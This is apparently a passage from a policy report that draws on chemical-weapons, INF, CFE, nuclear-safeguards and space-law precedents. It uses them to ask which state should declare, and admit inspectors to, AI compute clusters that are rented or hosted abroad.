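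### Who opens the door to chemical inspectors?

Declaring a site and admitting inspectors to it are separate duties. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the main rights and duties during an inspection to the state whose facility is being inspected, even if the facility is on foreign soil. The host state must help the inspectors reach the facility and do their work. The OPCW notifies both states at the same time, and both must have accepted the inspectors.

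The rules also cover sites that involve countries outside the convention. A member with a base in a non-member's territory must do everything necessary to get inspectors in, and if the host refuses, the member must show that it tried. A member that hosts a non-member's base has a similar duty. However, if a non-member owns a building in a member's territory but doesn't control the place, the member must give inspectors access. Under the same rule, Finland would have to open the rented data centre to inspectors even if Norway had refused to join the AI treaty.

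The convention never defines a "facility of a State Party". According to the American analysis, the negotiators generally took it to mean military bases and other government property, but not private companies' sites. The state where a private site stands is responsible for its inspection, wherever the company is incorporated. By that reading, Britain would have to admit inspectors to an Amazon data centre in Britain, and the United States would have no part in it. This is only the American government's reading, so it doesn't bind anyone else, but the United States is also the government that would benefit most from it in an argument over Amazon. Nuclear safeguards and space law deal with private operators more directly.

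### Japan's shells in China

The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate rules for chemical weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory after 1925 without the other's consent. Both states must declare them. The state that abandoned them must provide the money, expertise and facilities to destroy them, and the territorial state must cooperate (OPCW, 2024).

The main case is the munitions that Japan's army left in China by 1945. By the end of February 2026, Japan had declared 183,133 items and destroyed 149,378 of them, or 82% (Government of Japan, 2026). The Government of China complains that the work has missed its deadline four times. Japan plans to finish at Haerbaling, in north-eastern China, by the end of 2027, according to an annex to an OPCW decision.

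Nobody disputes who has to pay, and China and Japan have worked together on the abandoned shells for decades despite their bad relations. But the work has been slow, even with a clear rule about responsibility. The shells are also a poor model for a secret cloud, because China never agreed to have them and Japan no longer wants them.

### American missiles at British bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a much better comparison, because the hosts were willing allies and the weapons were in active service. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the United States had 429 such missiles deployed, all on allies' territory, including 119 in Britain at the Greenham Common and Molesworth air bases.

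None of the allies joined the treaty. The Soviet Union had wanted West Germany to take part, but the United States insisted on a bilateral agreement to keep control of strategic decisions. The two superpowers had therefore agreed to inspections in countries that had made no commitment to allow them.

Two further sets of agreements filled this gap. On 11 December 1987, three days after signing the treaty, the United States made an agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. The *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991) permits Soviet inspections on the five countries' territory. The hosts took on no obligations under the treaty except those they expressly accepted. The United States "remains fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its facilities there.

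Ten days later, Britain made an agreement directly with the Soviet Union. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991) granted the Soviet Union inspection rights in Britain, and the Soviet Union undertook to follow the inspection rules strictly while there. British law still applied except where those rules specifically provided otherwise. The notes did not change the obligations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

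The United States made the declaration, and Britain did not have to make one. The United States listed its missiles, launchers and sites, including those in allied countries, and updated the figures every six months.

An inspection without much warning worked like this:

1. The Soviet Union told the United States at least 16 hours before its team would land. The United States immediately told Britain.
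2. Britain had 90 minutes to approve the flight plan, once it heard that the Soviet side had filed one.
3. The team landed at Greenham Common, where British and American officials could examine its equipment together and impound anything unrelated to the inspection.
4. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team named the base it wanted to see. Within an hour, the Americans had to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving that base.
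5. Britain chose the route and had to get the team there within nine hours.
6. The team could spend up to 24 hours at the base, or 32 if its escorts agreed.

The agreement gave the hosts real power over some matters. They could reject an inspector who had a criminal record or whom they or the Americans had once expelled, put their own officials on the escort team, and ask for a briefing afterwards. The United States also promised to get the hosts' express consent before accepting any change to the inspection rules that directly affected them. In exchange, the hosts had to run a communication line around the clock, keep escorts available at short notice and, in Richter's account, set up new units in their armed forces and ministries.

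British ministers wanted to show that they had not just let the Americans decide. One told Parliament that the inspections would take place with the government's "full knowledge, consent and co-operation", according to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates.

The first Soviet team in Britain, 20 people led by Vyacheslav Lebedev, landed at Greenham Common in July 1988 to count the cruise missiles (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988). In 1989 a minister called the system satisfactory for Britain and said both superpowers were pleased with it (Hansard, 1989). By November 1990 Soviet inspectors had carried out eight inspections in five visits (Hansard, 1990). Richter concludes that, across all the countries involved, the first round of inspections generally confirmed the figures the two sides had exchanged. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991.

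The inspection rights lasted 13 years and expired in 2001. The treaty itself ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal. The United States had accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's arrangements with the host countries had nothing to do with its end.

### Missiles that belonged to someone else

The INF Treaty covered only missiles that the United States or the Soviet Union owned, so it left out West Germany's Pershing IA missiles, even though they carried American nuclear warheads. The United States kept custody of the warheads, and West Germany couldn't use them without the American president's permission. The Soviet Union wanted the Pershings eliminated too, and a deal became possible only after Chancellor Helmut Kohl declared that West Germany would destroy them voluntarily. Inspectors under the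 treaty did not verify the missiles' destruction.

Before signing the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union supplied East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria with SS-23s, a type of missile the treaty banned for the superpowers. It did not list these missiles under the treaty, since they were no longer Soviet property. When the transfers came to light in 1990, American officials accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith.

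If the United States and China signed a similar two-country treaty on AI, GCHQ's cloud would be in much the same position as the German Pershings. An ally would be in charge of a system with an essential American part, and a treaty limited to American systems would not cover it. China would surely notice this gap and might demand a separate British promise before signing, as the Soviet Union did with West Germany. It would be wise to ask for inspections too.

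The SS-23s show the risk of counting chips by who owns them. A government could reduce its count by selling chips to a friendly state or company while its own agencies went on using them. A data centre can be sold without moving any hardware, whereas a buyer of missiles at least had to move them to its own bases.

### Tanks counted against their owner

Stationed forces were a larger problem for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, because hundreds of thousands of foreign troops were based in Germany when 22 states signed it in November 1990. The treaty limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each have 20,000 tanks, for example, and the members of each alliance divided that total among themselves.

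The treaty counted equipment against its owner's share wherever it was in the area. An American tank in Bavaria, for example, counted toward the American share, and the United States had to include it in the yearly report on its forces. Location still mattered, because the treaty also set lower limits for certain zones. No state could station forces in another member's territory without that member's agreement.

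Under the inspection protocol, if a site held only a foreign army's equipment, that army's government took over the rights and duties of the inspected state while the inspectors were inside. If several countries kept equipment at the same site, each took on those rights and duties for its own equipment. The host government handled the inspectors' arrival and travel.

This worked well for more than a decade. The members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the mid-1990s and inspected one another's forces thousands of times. The system failed where nobody would admit to owning the equipment. Separatist forces in Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan held tanks and artillery that the territorial governments couldn't reach and that no other state declared. Treaty officials called this equipment "unaccounted for and uncontrolled".

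In 1999 the members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe signed an adapted version that would have counted most ground equipment stationed abroad twice. Each state would have had a national ceiling for the equipment it owned and a territorial ceiling for all equipment on its soil, whoever owned it. An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. The host would therefore have had its own reason to keep count of foreign equipment.

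The adapted version of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe never took effect. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and withdrew completely on 7 November 2023. The United States and its NATO allies responded by suspending their own participation, so the treaty, though still formally in force, no longer limits the forces it was written for.

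Treaties therefore need to take a host's consent seriously. Moldova wanted the Russian forces to leave, but they stayed, and the dispute helped ruin a treaty among 30 states. Norway's rented chips would be a far smaller matter, but a treaty should still make clear that Finland can end the arrangement.

### Estonia's computers in Luxembourg

In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on what they called a data embassy. Estonia runs most of its public services online and has lived with the threat of Russian attack since it regained independence, so it wanted copies of essential records, such as its land and population registers, kept safely abroad. It chose a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government.

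Diplomatic law didn't clearly cover Estonia's server room in Luxembourg. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects an embassy's premises and archives, but the room isn't part of an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore wrote similar protection into their agreement. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, and its authorities may not search or seize the equipment. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

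These agreements don't require anyone to declare the servers to other countries, because no treaty limits what Estonia or Monaco may do with them. They also need few provisions on misuse, because if Estonian officials misused the servers, Estonia would answer for it under the ordinary law of state responsibility.

Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to AI. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. Under the draft, a foreign government that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia could have a data centre there that followed its own law. In another arrangement, a commercial cloud company could host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved. This would be close to the Norwegian example, with a third country's company hosting the data.

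An AI treaty could easily conflict with such an arrangement. Suppose Finland had promised Norway never to enter its server room, and then joined a treaty like the strict draft, which gives inspectors access within 24 hours. If Norway joined too, the later treaty would normally prevail between them. If Norway stayed out, Finland would have to break either its promise to Norway or its promise to China, a fellow member, to admit inspectors. The obvious remedy is to forbid members to make data-embassy agreements without an inspection clause. Older agreements would need amending, with the guest state's consent.

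### Applying the old rules to rented chips

The table applies each model to Norway's cluster in Finland. The American company owns the chips, so a rule based on which state owns them would give no answer. For the missile and tank treaties, the table therefore treats the rented chips as if they belonged to Norway.

| Model | Who declares the chips | Who lets inspectors in | Who answers for a forbidden run |
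|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Finland, and Norway if renting is possession | Finland, because the site is private | Norway; Finland too if it knowingly allowed the run |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Norway | Norway, with Finland's consent in advance | Norway |
| Conventional forces, 1990 | Norway | Norway inside the site, Finland on the way there | Norway |
| Conventional forces, 1999 version | Norway under its national ceiling, Finland under its territorial ceiling | As in 1990 | Norway for the run; each state for exceeding its own ceiling |
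| Data embassy | No one | No one, unless Norway agrees | Norway, under general law |

None of the arrangements in the table gave a role to the home state of the companies that built or maintained the equipment, although many American contractors worked on allied forces' weapons. That would help Washington if China ever argued that the United States should declare Amazon's machines abroad, but it isn't decisive, because those contractors, unlike Amazon, didn't own the weapons and couldn't switch them off.

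The territorial rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the simplest result for the British and Australian clouds. Each country would declare the machines on its soil and let the inspectors in, regardless of who owns the machines.

The agreement with the missile hosts is still useful in these two cases, but with the roles reversed. In 1987 the United States could accept full responsibility because its own air force held the missiles at Greenham Common. Only Britain could honestly make that promise about a model that GCHQ was training. The United States would help, as the hosts did then, by undertaking to let Amazon give Britain the serial numbers and maintenance records it needed for its declaration, and not to punish the company for cooperating with inspectors.

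Finland might also want the protection that the missile hosts had against changes to the rules. An AI treaty would probably need to lower its thresholds as training became more efficient, and each reduction could bring more of a host's buildings under inspection. But if every host could block a change, the treaty might soon be out of date.

The harder difference is that a cruise missile had a known purpose, commander and base. It had one owner, and it was forbidden even in a shelter. A chip is lawful until someone runs a prohibited program on it, and three or four parties may have some claim to be in charge of it. One company may own it, a subsidiary may maintain it, and a foreign agency may decide what it calculates. A bank may hold the title until the company has paid for it.

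A chip's use can also change much faster than its location. The INF Treaty allowed up to 25 days to move missiles between sites and required a report within 48 hours of the move. An agency could stop a forbidden training run and start sorting documents on the same chips within minutes. With a fast enough connection and machines waiting in another country, it could also copy a half-trained model there and continue training. Every chip in both countries' registers would still be at its declared location.

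Inspectors who arrived a day after giving notice, as Soviet teams could in Britain, would therefore find the right number of chips but might learn nothing about what the chips had been used for the day before. The old treaties are good models for a register of hardware because chips, like missiles, can be counted and take time to move. They are much less helpful for training runs, because none of them needed rules for identifying who was using a weapon that several customers could rent in the same week.

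## How do treaties handle private operators and work paid for from abroad?

Nuclear power and spaceflight both depend on companies that often work for foreign customers, so governments have had to settle which state reports a private project and which state pays if it causes damage. The nuclear rules also separate the material in a country from the research its government sponsors, much as an AI treaty would have to separate chips from training runs.

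### Nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which use accounts and inspections to check whether a country has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each country's agreement with the agency follows a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

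The first paragraph of Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies safeguards to the material in all peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". If an AI treaty used the same words for chips and Norway rented an American company's cluster in Finland, Finland could be responsible through territory, the United States through jurisdiction and Norway through control. The wording makes it hard for anything to escape safeguards, but it doesn't determine which of these governments is responsible.

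Paragraph 91 assigns responsibility to one state, at least when material crosses a border. The exporting state is responsible until the importing state takes over, at a point the two agree on and no later than the material's arrival. A state isn't responsible merely because a shipment passes through its territory or travels in its aircraft. The paragraph doesn't mention ownership. If the same rule applied to chips and an American company shipped H100s to Finland, responsibility would pass from the United States to Finland even if the company still owned them. If Norway later rented the chips while they stayed in Finland, Finland would remain responsible. Britain and Australia would likewise be responsible for Amazon's chips in their countries from the day the chips arrived.

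Each state must also keep its own accounts of nuclear material, which the IAEA checks with independent measurements. In the European Union, a shared body, Euratom, helps with the declarations. The IAEA deals with governments, so under a similar AI treaty Britain would have to know how many chips were in its secret cloud, even if Amazon counted them. The IAEA decides how often to inspect a site partly by considering whether the site's operator is independent of the state's accounting system. A cloud that one part of the government uses and another part accounts for would presumably need more inspections.

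A state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. Under paragraph 14, it must report the total amount withdrawn and confirm that it will not make weapons from the material while safeguards are suspended. The IAEA has to agree to the timing and the reporting arrangements, but it does not approve the military activity or learn anything classified about it. Australia began negotiating such an arrangement in 2023 for the nuclear-powered submarines it plans to acquire with British and American help.

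Intelligence agencies would probably like the same terms. Australia could report that it had withdrawn, say, 650 H100s for its secret cloud, promise not to train a forbidden model on them and disclose nothing else. But an agency could start a forbidden training run on withdrawn chips the same day, whereas a navy would have to remove the fuel from a submarine's reactor and process it before anyone could make a bomb from it.

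The full safeguards obligations also apply only to countries without nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States accept safeguards on civilian sites under voluntary offers. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an article-by-article analysis of the American arrangements, calls the underlying agreement a voluntary offer. Of the three countries in the British and Australian cases, only Australia has accepted the full obligations. An AI treaty with the same two classes of member would exempt some of the countries with the most chips from its full obligations.

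### Research that a government sponsors

Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 track nuclear material, so they can miss a weapons programme that hasn't yet used any. For example, engineers can bring uranium-enrichment centrifuges to an advanced stage of development without putting uranium in them. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck explain in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010) that the discovery of Iraq's violations in 1991 led to a long review of the safeguards system. That review produced the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. States accept it separately from their basic safeguards agreement.

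Article 2.a.(i) requires a state to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, anywhere in the world, if the research is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" that state. Funding alone is enough, so the clause covers more than the "government-controlled" research described in the Congressional Research Service's summary.

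Non-binding advice in the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) interprets the clause as covering any such research the state is involved in, for example through ownership, funding, administrative control or licensing. The declaration should name the organisation doing the work, give its address and explain the state's connection with it. Each location needs a separate entry, even if it is in another country.

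The guidelines include sample declarations by an imaginary country, Ruritania. It declares a study of nuclear waste at a research centre in neighbouring Uratopia because Ruritanian specialists take part. It also declares a private company's enrichment project in a Ruritanian government laboratory, and a computer program for simulating reactor fuel that a university is developing with money from power companies and a ministry. States with an Additional Protocol may therefore already have to declare work that consists entirely of computing, including work abroad.

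The companion clause, Article 2.b.(i), covers research on a state's territory that has none of these links to the state. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report such research, and only on the sensitive subjects of enrichment, the reprocessing of spent fuel, and the processing of certain highly radioactive waste.

The difference between the two clauses came from a dispute about how much governments know. The first draft required states to describe all relevant research "to the extent known" to them. In December 1995 Germany objected that many bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear research themselves, often without having to register it or get a licence. Several countries wanted to make the reporting duty subject to national law. The IAEA's staff replied that a state could then make the protocol ineffective by passing a law.

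In October 1996 the chairman moved private research into a separate clause, although most speakers had opposed the idea. Mexico thought the phrase "every reasonable effort" was so vague that it would create loopholes, while Britain insisted that it was a serious obligation. The chairman agreed with Britain, and also accepted its view that the main clause covered all research linked in any way to the state.

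The chairman's draft of Article 2.a.(i) covered research "anywhere in" the declaring state. The adopted text has only "anywhere", so the duty applies worldwide. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the next revision of this clause as editorial, so the negotiators seem to have spent little time on "anywhere", the word that matters most for work abroad.

### Renting chips at home and abroad

An AI treaty could adapt both clauses. Each party would declare every training run above a threshold, anywhere in the world, that it funded, specifically authorised or controlled, or that someone carried out on its behalf. It would also make every reasonable effort to report any other large run on its territory.

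The first clause clearly requires Britain to declare a GCHQ run on Amazon's machines in Britain, because Britain pays for the run, controls it and benefits from it. For the same reason, Australia must declare what its agencies train. Neither result depends on who owns the chips or whether Amazon's engineers help.

In the rented-cluster example, Norway would declare its training run and give the Finnish address. Finland would also have to make a reasonable effort to report the run, perhaps by requiring data centres to name any customer renting more than a set number of chips. The IAEA's guidelines describe the second clause as covering the private sector, but its text covers any work the host state is not involved in, which would include another government's. If Norway stayed out of the treaty, Finland's report might be the only one. If Norway copied a half-trained model to machines in Sweden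 and continued training there, it would have to add a second entry for the Swedish site.

The United States would not have to declare either run merely because the provider was American. The negotiators of the Additional Protocol accepted that ordinary regulation, such as industrial safety rules, did not give a government enough authority to obtain information about private research. By analogy, the US government's general power over companies would not make it the sponsor of everything Amazon hosts.

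The United States could still have to declare a foreign government's training run if it "specifically" authorised that run. An export licence for chips wouldn't count, because it authorises a shipment rather than a training run. But if Congress required Amazon to get permission before supporting any large run for a foreign government, each permission would specifically authorise a run, and the United States would have to declare it. A complete ban on supporting forbidden runs would avoid this, because officials would have nothing to approve.

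The Additional Protocol also requires the supplier's home state to report its exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm what it received. In one of the sample declarations, Ruritania confirms the arrival of 24 control rods. The United States could similarly report chips shipped to Australia without knowing what the Signals Directorate did with them.

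The protocol's rules would need some changes. They require only a general description of each project, whereas a limit on training needs a figure in FLOP. They also let states update most of their research entries once a year, and the 90-day runs discussed earlier would be over long before then. "Funded" might cover too much, since a government could have to declare the work of every university that spent a public grant on a large run. "On behalf of" might cover too little. If GCHQ bought a copy of a commercial model, nobody would have trained it on Britain's behalf. If GCHQ had paid the developer in advance to add a capability it wanted, it would be much less clear whether the training was on Britain's behalf.

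### Who launched the satellite?

Space law makes governments answer for companies in a way that general international law does not. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, even if a private company carries them out. Article VI also requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and continuously supervise the company's activities. The treaty doesn't define "national activities" or "appropriate".

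A similar article in an AI treaty would place a heavy burden on the United States. Amazon's work for GCHQ would arguably be an American national activity, so the United States would have to approve it and supervise it continuously. GCHQ would then have to show American officials some of what it was running, or the United States could breach the treaty by supervising too little. For the Australian cloud, the United States could argue that Amazon's local subsidiary is an Australian company and that Australia is the appropriate state. Britain and Australia would still answer for their own agencies.

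Liability for damage depends on a different idea, the "launching state". A state becomes one by launching an object, by procuring its launch, or by having its territory or its facility used for the launch. One satellite can therefore have several launching states. The table gives the cloud computing equivalent of each of these four ways.

| Space law | Cloud equivalent | British and Australian clouds | Norway's cluster in Finland |
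|---|---|---|---|
| Launches the object | Runs the workload | Britain or Australia; perhaps the United States, if Amazon's part counts as American | Norway; perhaps the United States |
| Procures the launch | Orders the computing | Britain or Australia | Norway |
| Territory | Country where the machines stand | Britain or Australia | Finland |
| Facility | Data centre | Unclear if a company owns it | Unclear, because a company owns it |

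The table lists the United States only as a possibility, because lawyers disagree about whether a country becomes a launching state when one of its companies carries out a launch.

That doubt could be expensive, because under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), launching states must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. If several states launched an object jointly, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. The state that pays can seek contributions from the others. They can agree in advance how to divide the cost, but their agreement doesn't limit the victim's rights.

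Suppose a model that GCHQ had trained on Amazon's machines did $500 million of damage to Chinese power stations. If the United States counted as a joint participant, China could demand the full amount from the United States, which would then have to recover it from Britain. Before allowing Amazon to sign another such contract, the United States would surely want Britain to promise to pay for any damage.

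This rule would do much less about a forbidden training run that hurt nobody. The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, and an unused model on a server causes none of these. Governments also have little experience of sharing compensation payments, even for space accidents. The Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite crashed there, but the satellite was entirely Soviet, so there was no other state to share the payment with.

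### Two satellites missing from the register

The *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which opened for signature in 1975, requires a launching state to enter each object in a national register and report it to the United Nations. If there are several launching states, they must jointly decide which one will register the object (Article II). The convention sets no deadline for this decision and has no default rule for cases where they fail to agree.

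New Skies, a Dutch company, bought two communications satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, from the American company Lockheed Martin. The French company Arianespace launched both from French territory in 2002, and New Skies became the owner only once they were in orbit. No state registered them with the United Nations.

The UN's online index listed the satellites as "for Netherlands". The Dutch government objected in a diplomatic note (United Nations, *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003*, 2003). It argued that people outside Dutch jurisdiction or control had launched the satellites and put them in position, so the Netherlands was not a launching state and had no duty to register them. But it accepted international responsibility for their operation after the transfer and claimed jurisdiction and control over them.

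*Lost in Space*, an analysis on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, rejects the Dutch argument. A Dutch company had ordered the satellites, and Lockheed Martin's press release described NSS-6 as built "for New Skies", so the Netherlands had in effect procured the launches. France was plainly also a launching state, because the launches took place on its territory, and the United States probably was one through Lockheed Martin. The word "procures" is vague enough to allow the Dutch reading, though that reading seems the weaker one.

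The satellite NSS-7 was retired to a higher orbit in January 2024, after almost 22 years of service during which no state had registered it with the United Nations. Three months later, the Dutch notice in the UN's *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2024) still listed its UN registration as "No", although the satellite was in the Netherlands' national registry.

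An intelligence agency could copy the Dutch argument. If a treaty applied to states that "train or procure the training of" a large model, Norway could have an American company train one in Finland and deliver it complete. Norway would claim that it had bought a finished product and that someone else was responsible for the training. The nuclear formula is harder to evade because it also depends on who funded the work and for whom the company did it.

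Under a proposal on the EJIL Blog, the state that provides the launch site would register the object by default, unless another launching state agreed to do so. If one country operated a site in another, as Russia does at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, the operating state would be responsible for registration. Under this rule, France would have insisted that Arianespace's contract require registration. Lockheed Martin would have passed the demand to New Skies, which would have had to ask the Dutch government before signing.

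*Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), found that countries with launch sites usually try to get the customer's state to register the satellite. Some refuse to authorise a launch until a state has agreed to register it. Ownership and effective control were among the most common tests for deciding which state should register it. The study used questionnaires or interviews from 46 states and the European Space Agency.

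One anonymous official said their country used to look for the state with its "hand on the joystick", but now looks for the state with legal authority over whoever is holding it. If GCHQ's own staff start and stop the workloads on its cloud, that state is Britain under either test. If Amazon's employees do that on GCHQ's orders, the first test is harder to apply, and under the second the state might be the United States.

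Finland could use the same method by forbidding data centres from renting out large clusters until the customer's government has promised to declare them. The timing would be more difficult, because a cloud customer can rent chips in minutes, while partners in a space mission often begin discussing registration years before the launch. Finland would therefore need standing agreements with the governments concerned, as some states with spaceports have.

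### Testing the two models

The table shows what each body of law would assign if an AI treaty copied it, assuming that all the states have joined and that the nuclear rules apply to them equally.

| | Nuclear model | Space model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the British cloud | Britain declares | Britain, after agreeing with the United States if both count as launching states |
| Chips in the Australian cloud | Australia declares | Australia, with a weaker case for involving the United States |
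| Norway's rented chips | Finland declares | Norway, Finland and perhaps the United States agree on one |
| A training run | The sponsoring state declares; the host makes reasonable efforts | No separate declaration; a register entry gives only a "general function" |
| The American role | Reports exports, and declares any run it sponsors | May have to supervise Amazon and share liability |

For declarations, the nuclear model is clearly better. It requires Britain and Australia to report both the machines and the workloads, and it covers Norway's cluster without requiring three governments to negotiate first. It also prevents the United States from learning its allies' secrets unless an American agency takes part. Its most serious gap is the military exemption, which would remove the secret clouds from monitoring.

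If China wanted the American government to answer for what American companies do abroad, the space model would suit it better. But that model ties responsibility to the launch, and the conventions have no procedure for ending a launching state's liability when the satellite changes owners. A cluster can change customers every week, so if Finland and the United States remained liable for everything it ever did, they would be answering for customers they had never heard of.

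Secrecy is also a problem for a register like the one for space, because the Registration Convention guarantees "full and open access" to the space register. The convention has no exception for military satellites, yet UNOOSA found that some states regard them as "deniable" and think they needn't register them. Others register them with descriptions such as "Satellite conducting missions assigned by the Government". Entries in a public register of secret clouds would probably be just as vague. The IAEA, by contrast, has to keep what it learns confidential, and if a state considers the design of a plant especially sensitive, the agency will study the documents on the state's own premises. GCHQ would dislike a similar arrangement for clouds, but much less than a public register.

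Even the space register is incomplete. In 2023, states had registered 15,550 of almost 17,000 satellites, or about 92%. By February 2026 the share was about 85%, according to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, though the office was still processing new submissions. Some governments said they had not registered a satellite because they expected another state to do so.

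The UN can identify satellites missing from its register by comparing it with other sources, including the US Space Force's public tracking data. Everyone knew that NSS-7 existed, where it was and which company ran it, so the dispute over its registration did little practical harm. Nobody keeps a comparable catalogue of training runs. If Norway, Finland and the United States each expected one of the others to declare a run, the treaty's other members might never learn about it.

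## Which state should declare the machines?

A treaty can avoid gaps like those in the satellite register by naming one state to declare each cluster. Four rules are possible. Under a host rule, the state where the machines are located declares them. Under a customer rule, the state whose agency decides what runs on them declares them. Under a provider rule, the cloud company's home state does. Under a confirmation rule, one state declares the cluster, and the other states connected with it compare the declared figures with their own.

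Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, so almost any treaty would need one of these rules. The technical literature mostly assumes the host rule. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume a government that can constrain private companies "within its territory", and leave open which organisations should do the checking.

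The strict draft by Scher and colleagues could support two rules. One paragraph covers clusters within the parties' "jurisdiction", while under another the parties provide a register of "their" clusters, which could mean the ones they use.

Six practical tests help to choose between the rules. The declaring state should know the facts and be able to let inspectors in and stop the workload. The rule should leave no machine out, count none twice and expose as few secrets as possible.

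### Three clusters and five totals

Suppose an American company runs three clusters of H100s for allied intelligence agencies. Cluster A is in Britain and has 2,000 chips, which British agencies use. Cluster B is in Australia and has 650, which Australian agencies use. Cluster C is in Finland and has 500, which British agencies also use. The numbers are invented, although B's matches the earlier estimate of how many chips a fifth of one year's Australian funding could buy.

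All three clusters are big enough to break the strict draft's ban. If each chip runs at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, as in the earlier estimates, A could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, B in six and C in eight.

| Who declares | Britain | Australia | Finland | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 2,000 | 650 | 500 | 0 | 3,150 |
| Customer state | 2,500 | 650 | 0 | 0 | 3,150 |
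| Provider's home state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,150 | 3,150 |
| Every connected state | 2,500 | 650 | 500 | 3,150 | 6,800 |
| Each state points to another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The host, customer and provider rules all give the correct total, because each chip in the example has one location, one customer and one provider. If every connected state declares, the total is more than twice the real number, because A and B are each counted twice and C three times. Serial numbers would let the treaty's staff remove the duplicates, but the strict draft requires them only "where available". A government that saw only national totals could not correct for the double counting.

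The states' declarations could total zero without any state lying. Britain could say that the company owns the chips, the United States could say that the chips are abroad, Finland could say that C's only user is British, and Australia could say that B's owner is American.

The host and customer rules give the same result for A and B, which resemble the real British and Australian clouds, and differ only on the 500 chips in C. Britain and Australia therefore have little reason to argue about these two rules unless they plan to put machines abroad. But both have a strong reason to care about the provider rule, which would let Washington report all their machines.

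### The host state declares

A government has far more power to find chips in its own country than anywhere else. According to Scher and colleagues, it can require owners to report their clusters, examine distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres and send the police to investigate. Britain could do none of this in Finland without Finnish help.

Finland also controls access to the building. It can admit inspectors, and it can stop a forbidden run by cutting off the electricity, even if it knows nothing about the code. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the only measure that stays reliable if monitoring leaves doubts. This would be drastic because it would also stop the permitted work.

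A register based on location is also easy to keep up to date. If Britain lent C to Australia for a month, no chip would move and Finland's entry would still be correct. When chips do cross a border, the strict draft requires the sending and receiving states to arrange the route, custody and receipt with the treaty's central body, so a shipment should not go missing from both states' registers.

Finland would not necessarily know who was using C or what for. It could pass a law requiring the company to report its chips and count all 500 correctly without learning that they served British intelligence. That is acceptable for a register of machines, but the host's declaration would be of little use in determining whether anyone is breaking the treaty.

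The host rule has a gap when a cluster crosses a border. The strict draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a combined connection faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together on the same workload. Suppose Britain linked ten H100s in London to ten in Helsinki. Together they would exceed the limit of 16, but each country would host only ten, and Finland might not know about the ones in London. A host rule must therefore cover parts of clusters, and someone who knows about the link must tell both hosts.

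There is also a gap if the host state hasn't joined the treaty. The strict draft would deny non-members the right to own or operate without supervision any chips that could lead to superintelligence. Under a less demanding treaty, another state would have to declare the machines instead.

### The customer state declares

Under the customer rule, the state that declares the machines usually also answers for their use. Britain knows what its agencies run on C and can stop it within minutes. Britain could also declare the cluster without telling Finland or the United States anything new about the workload.

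The customer rule also shows each country's capacity more accurately. In the example, British agencies use 2,500 chips, but Britain declares only 2,000 under the host rule. If a treaty limited each country's total, the host rule would let Britain stay under its limit by renting more machines in Finland, which the customer rule would prevent.

Requiring the customer's state to declare the machines works well when one government has a cluster to itself for years, as in a secret cloud. In an ordinary data centre, a bank might use a chip in the morning and a university might use the same chip in the afternoon. If it had no customer at night, no state would have to declare it then.

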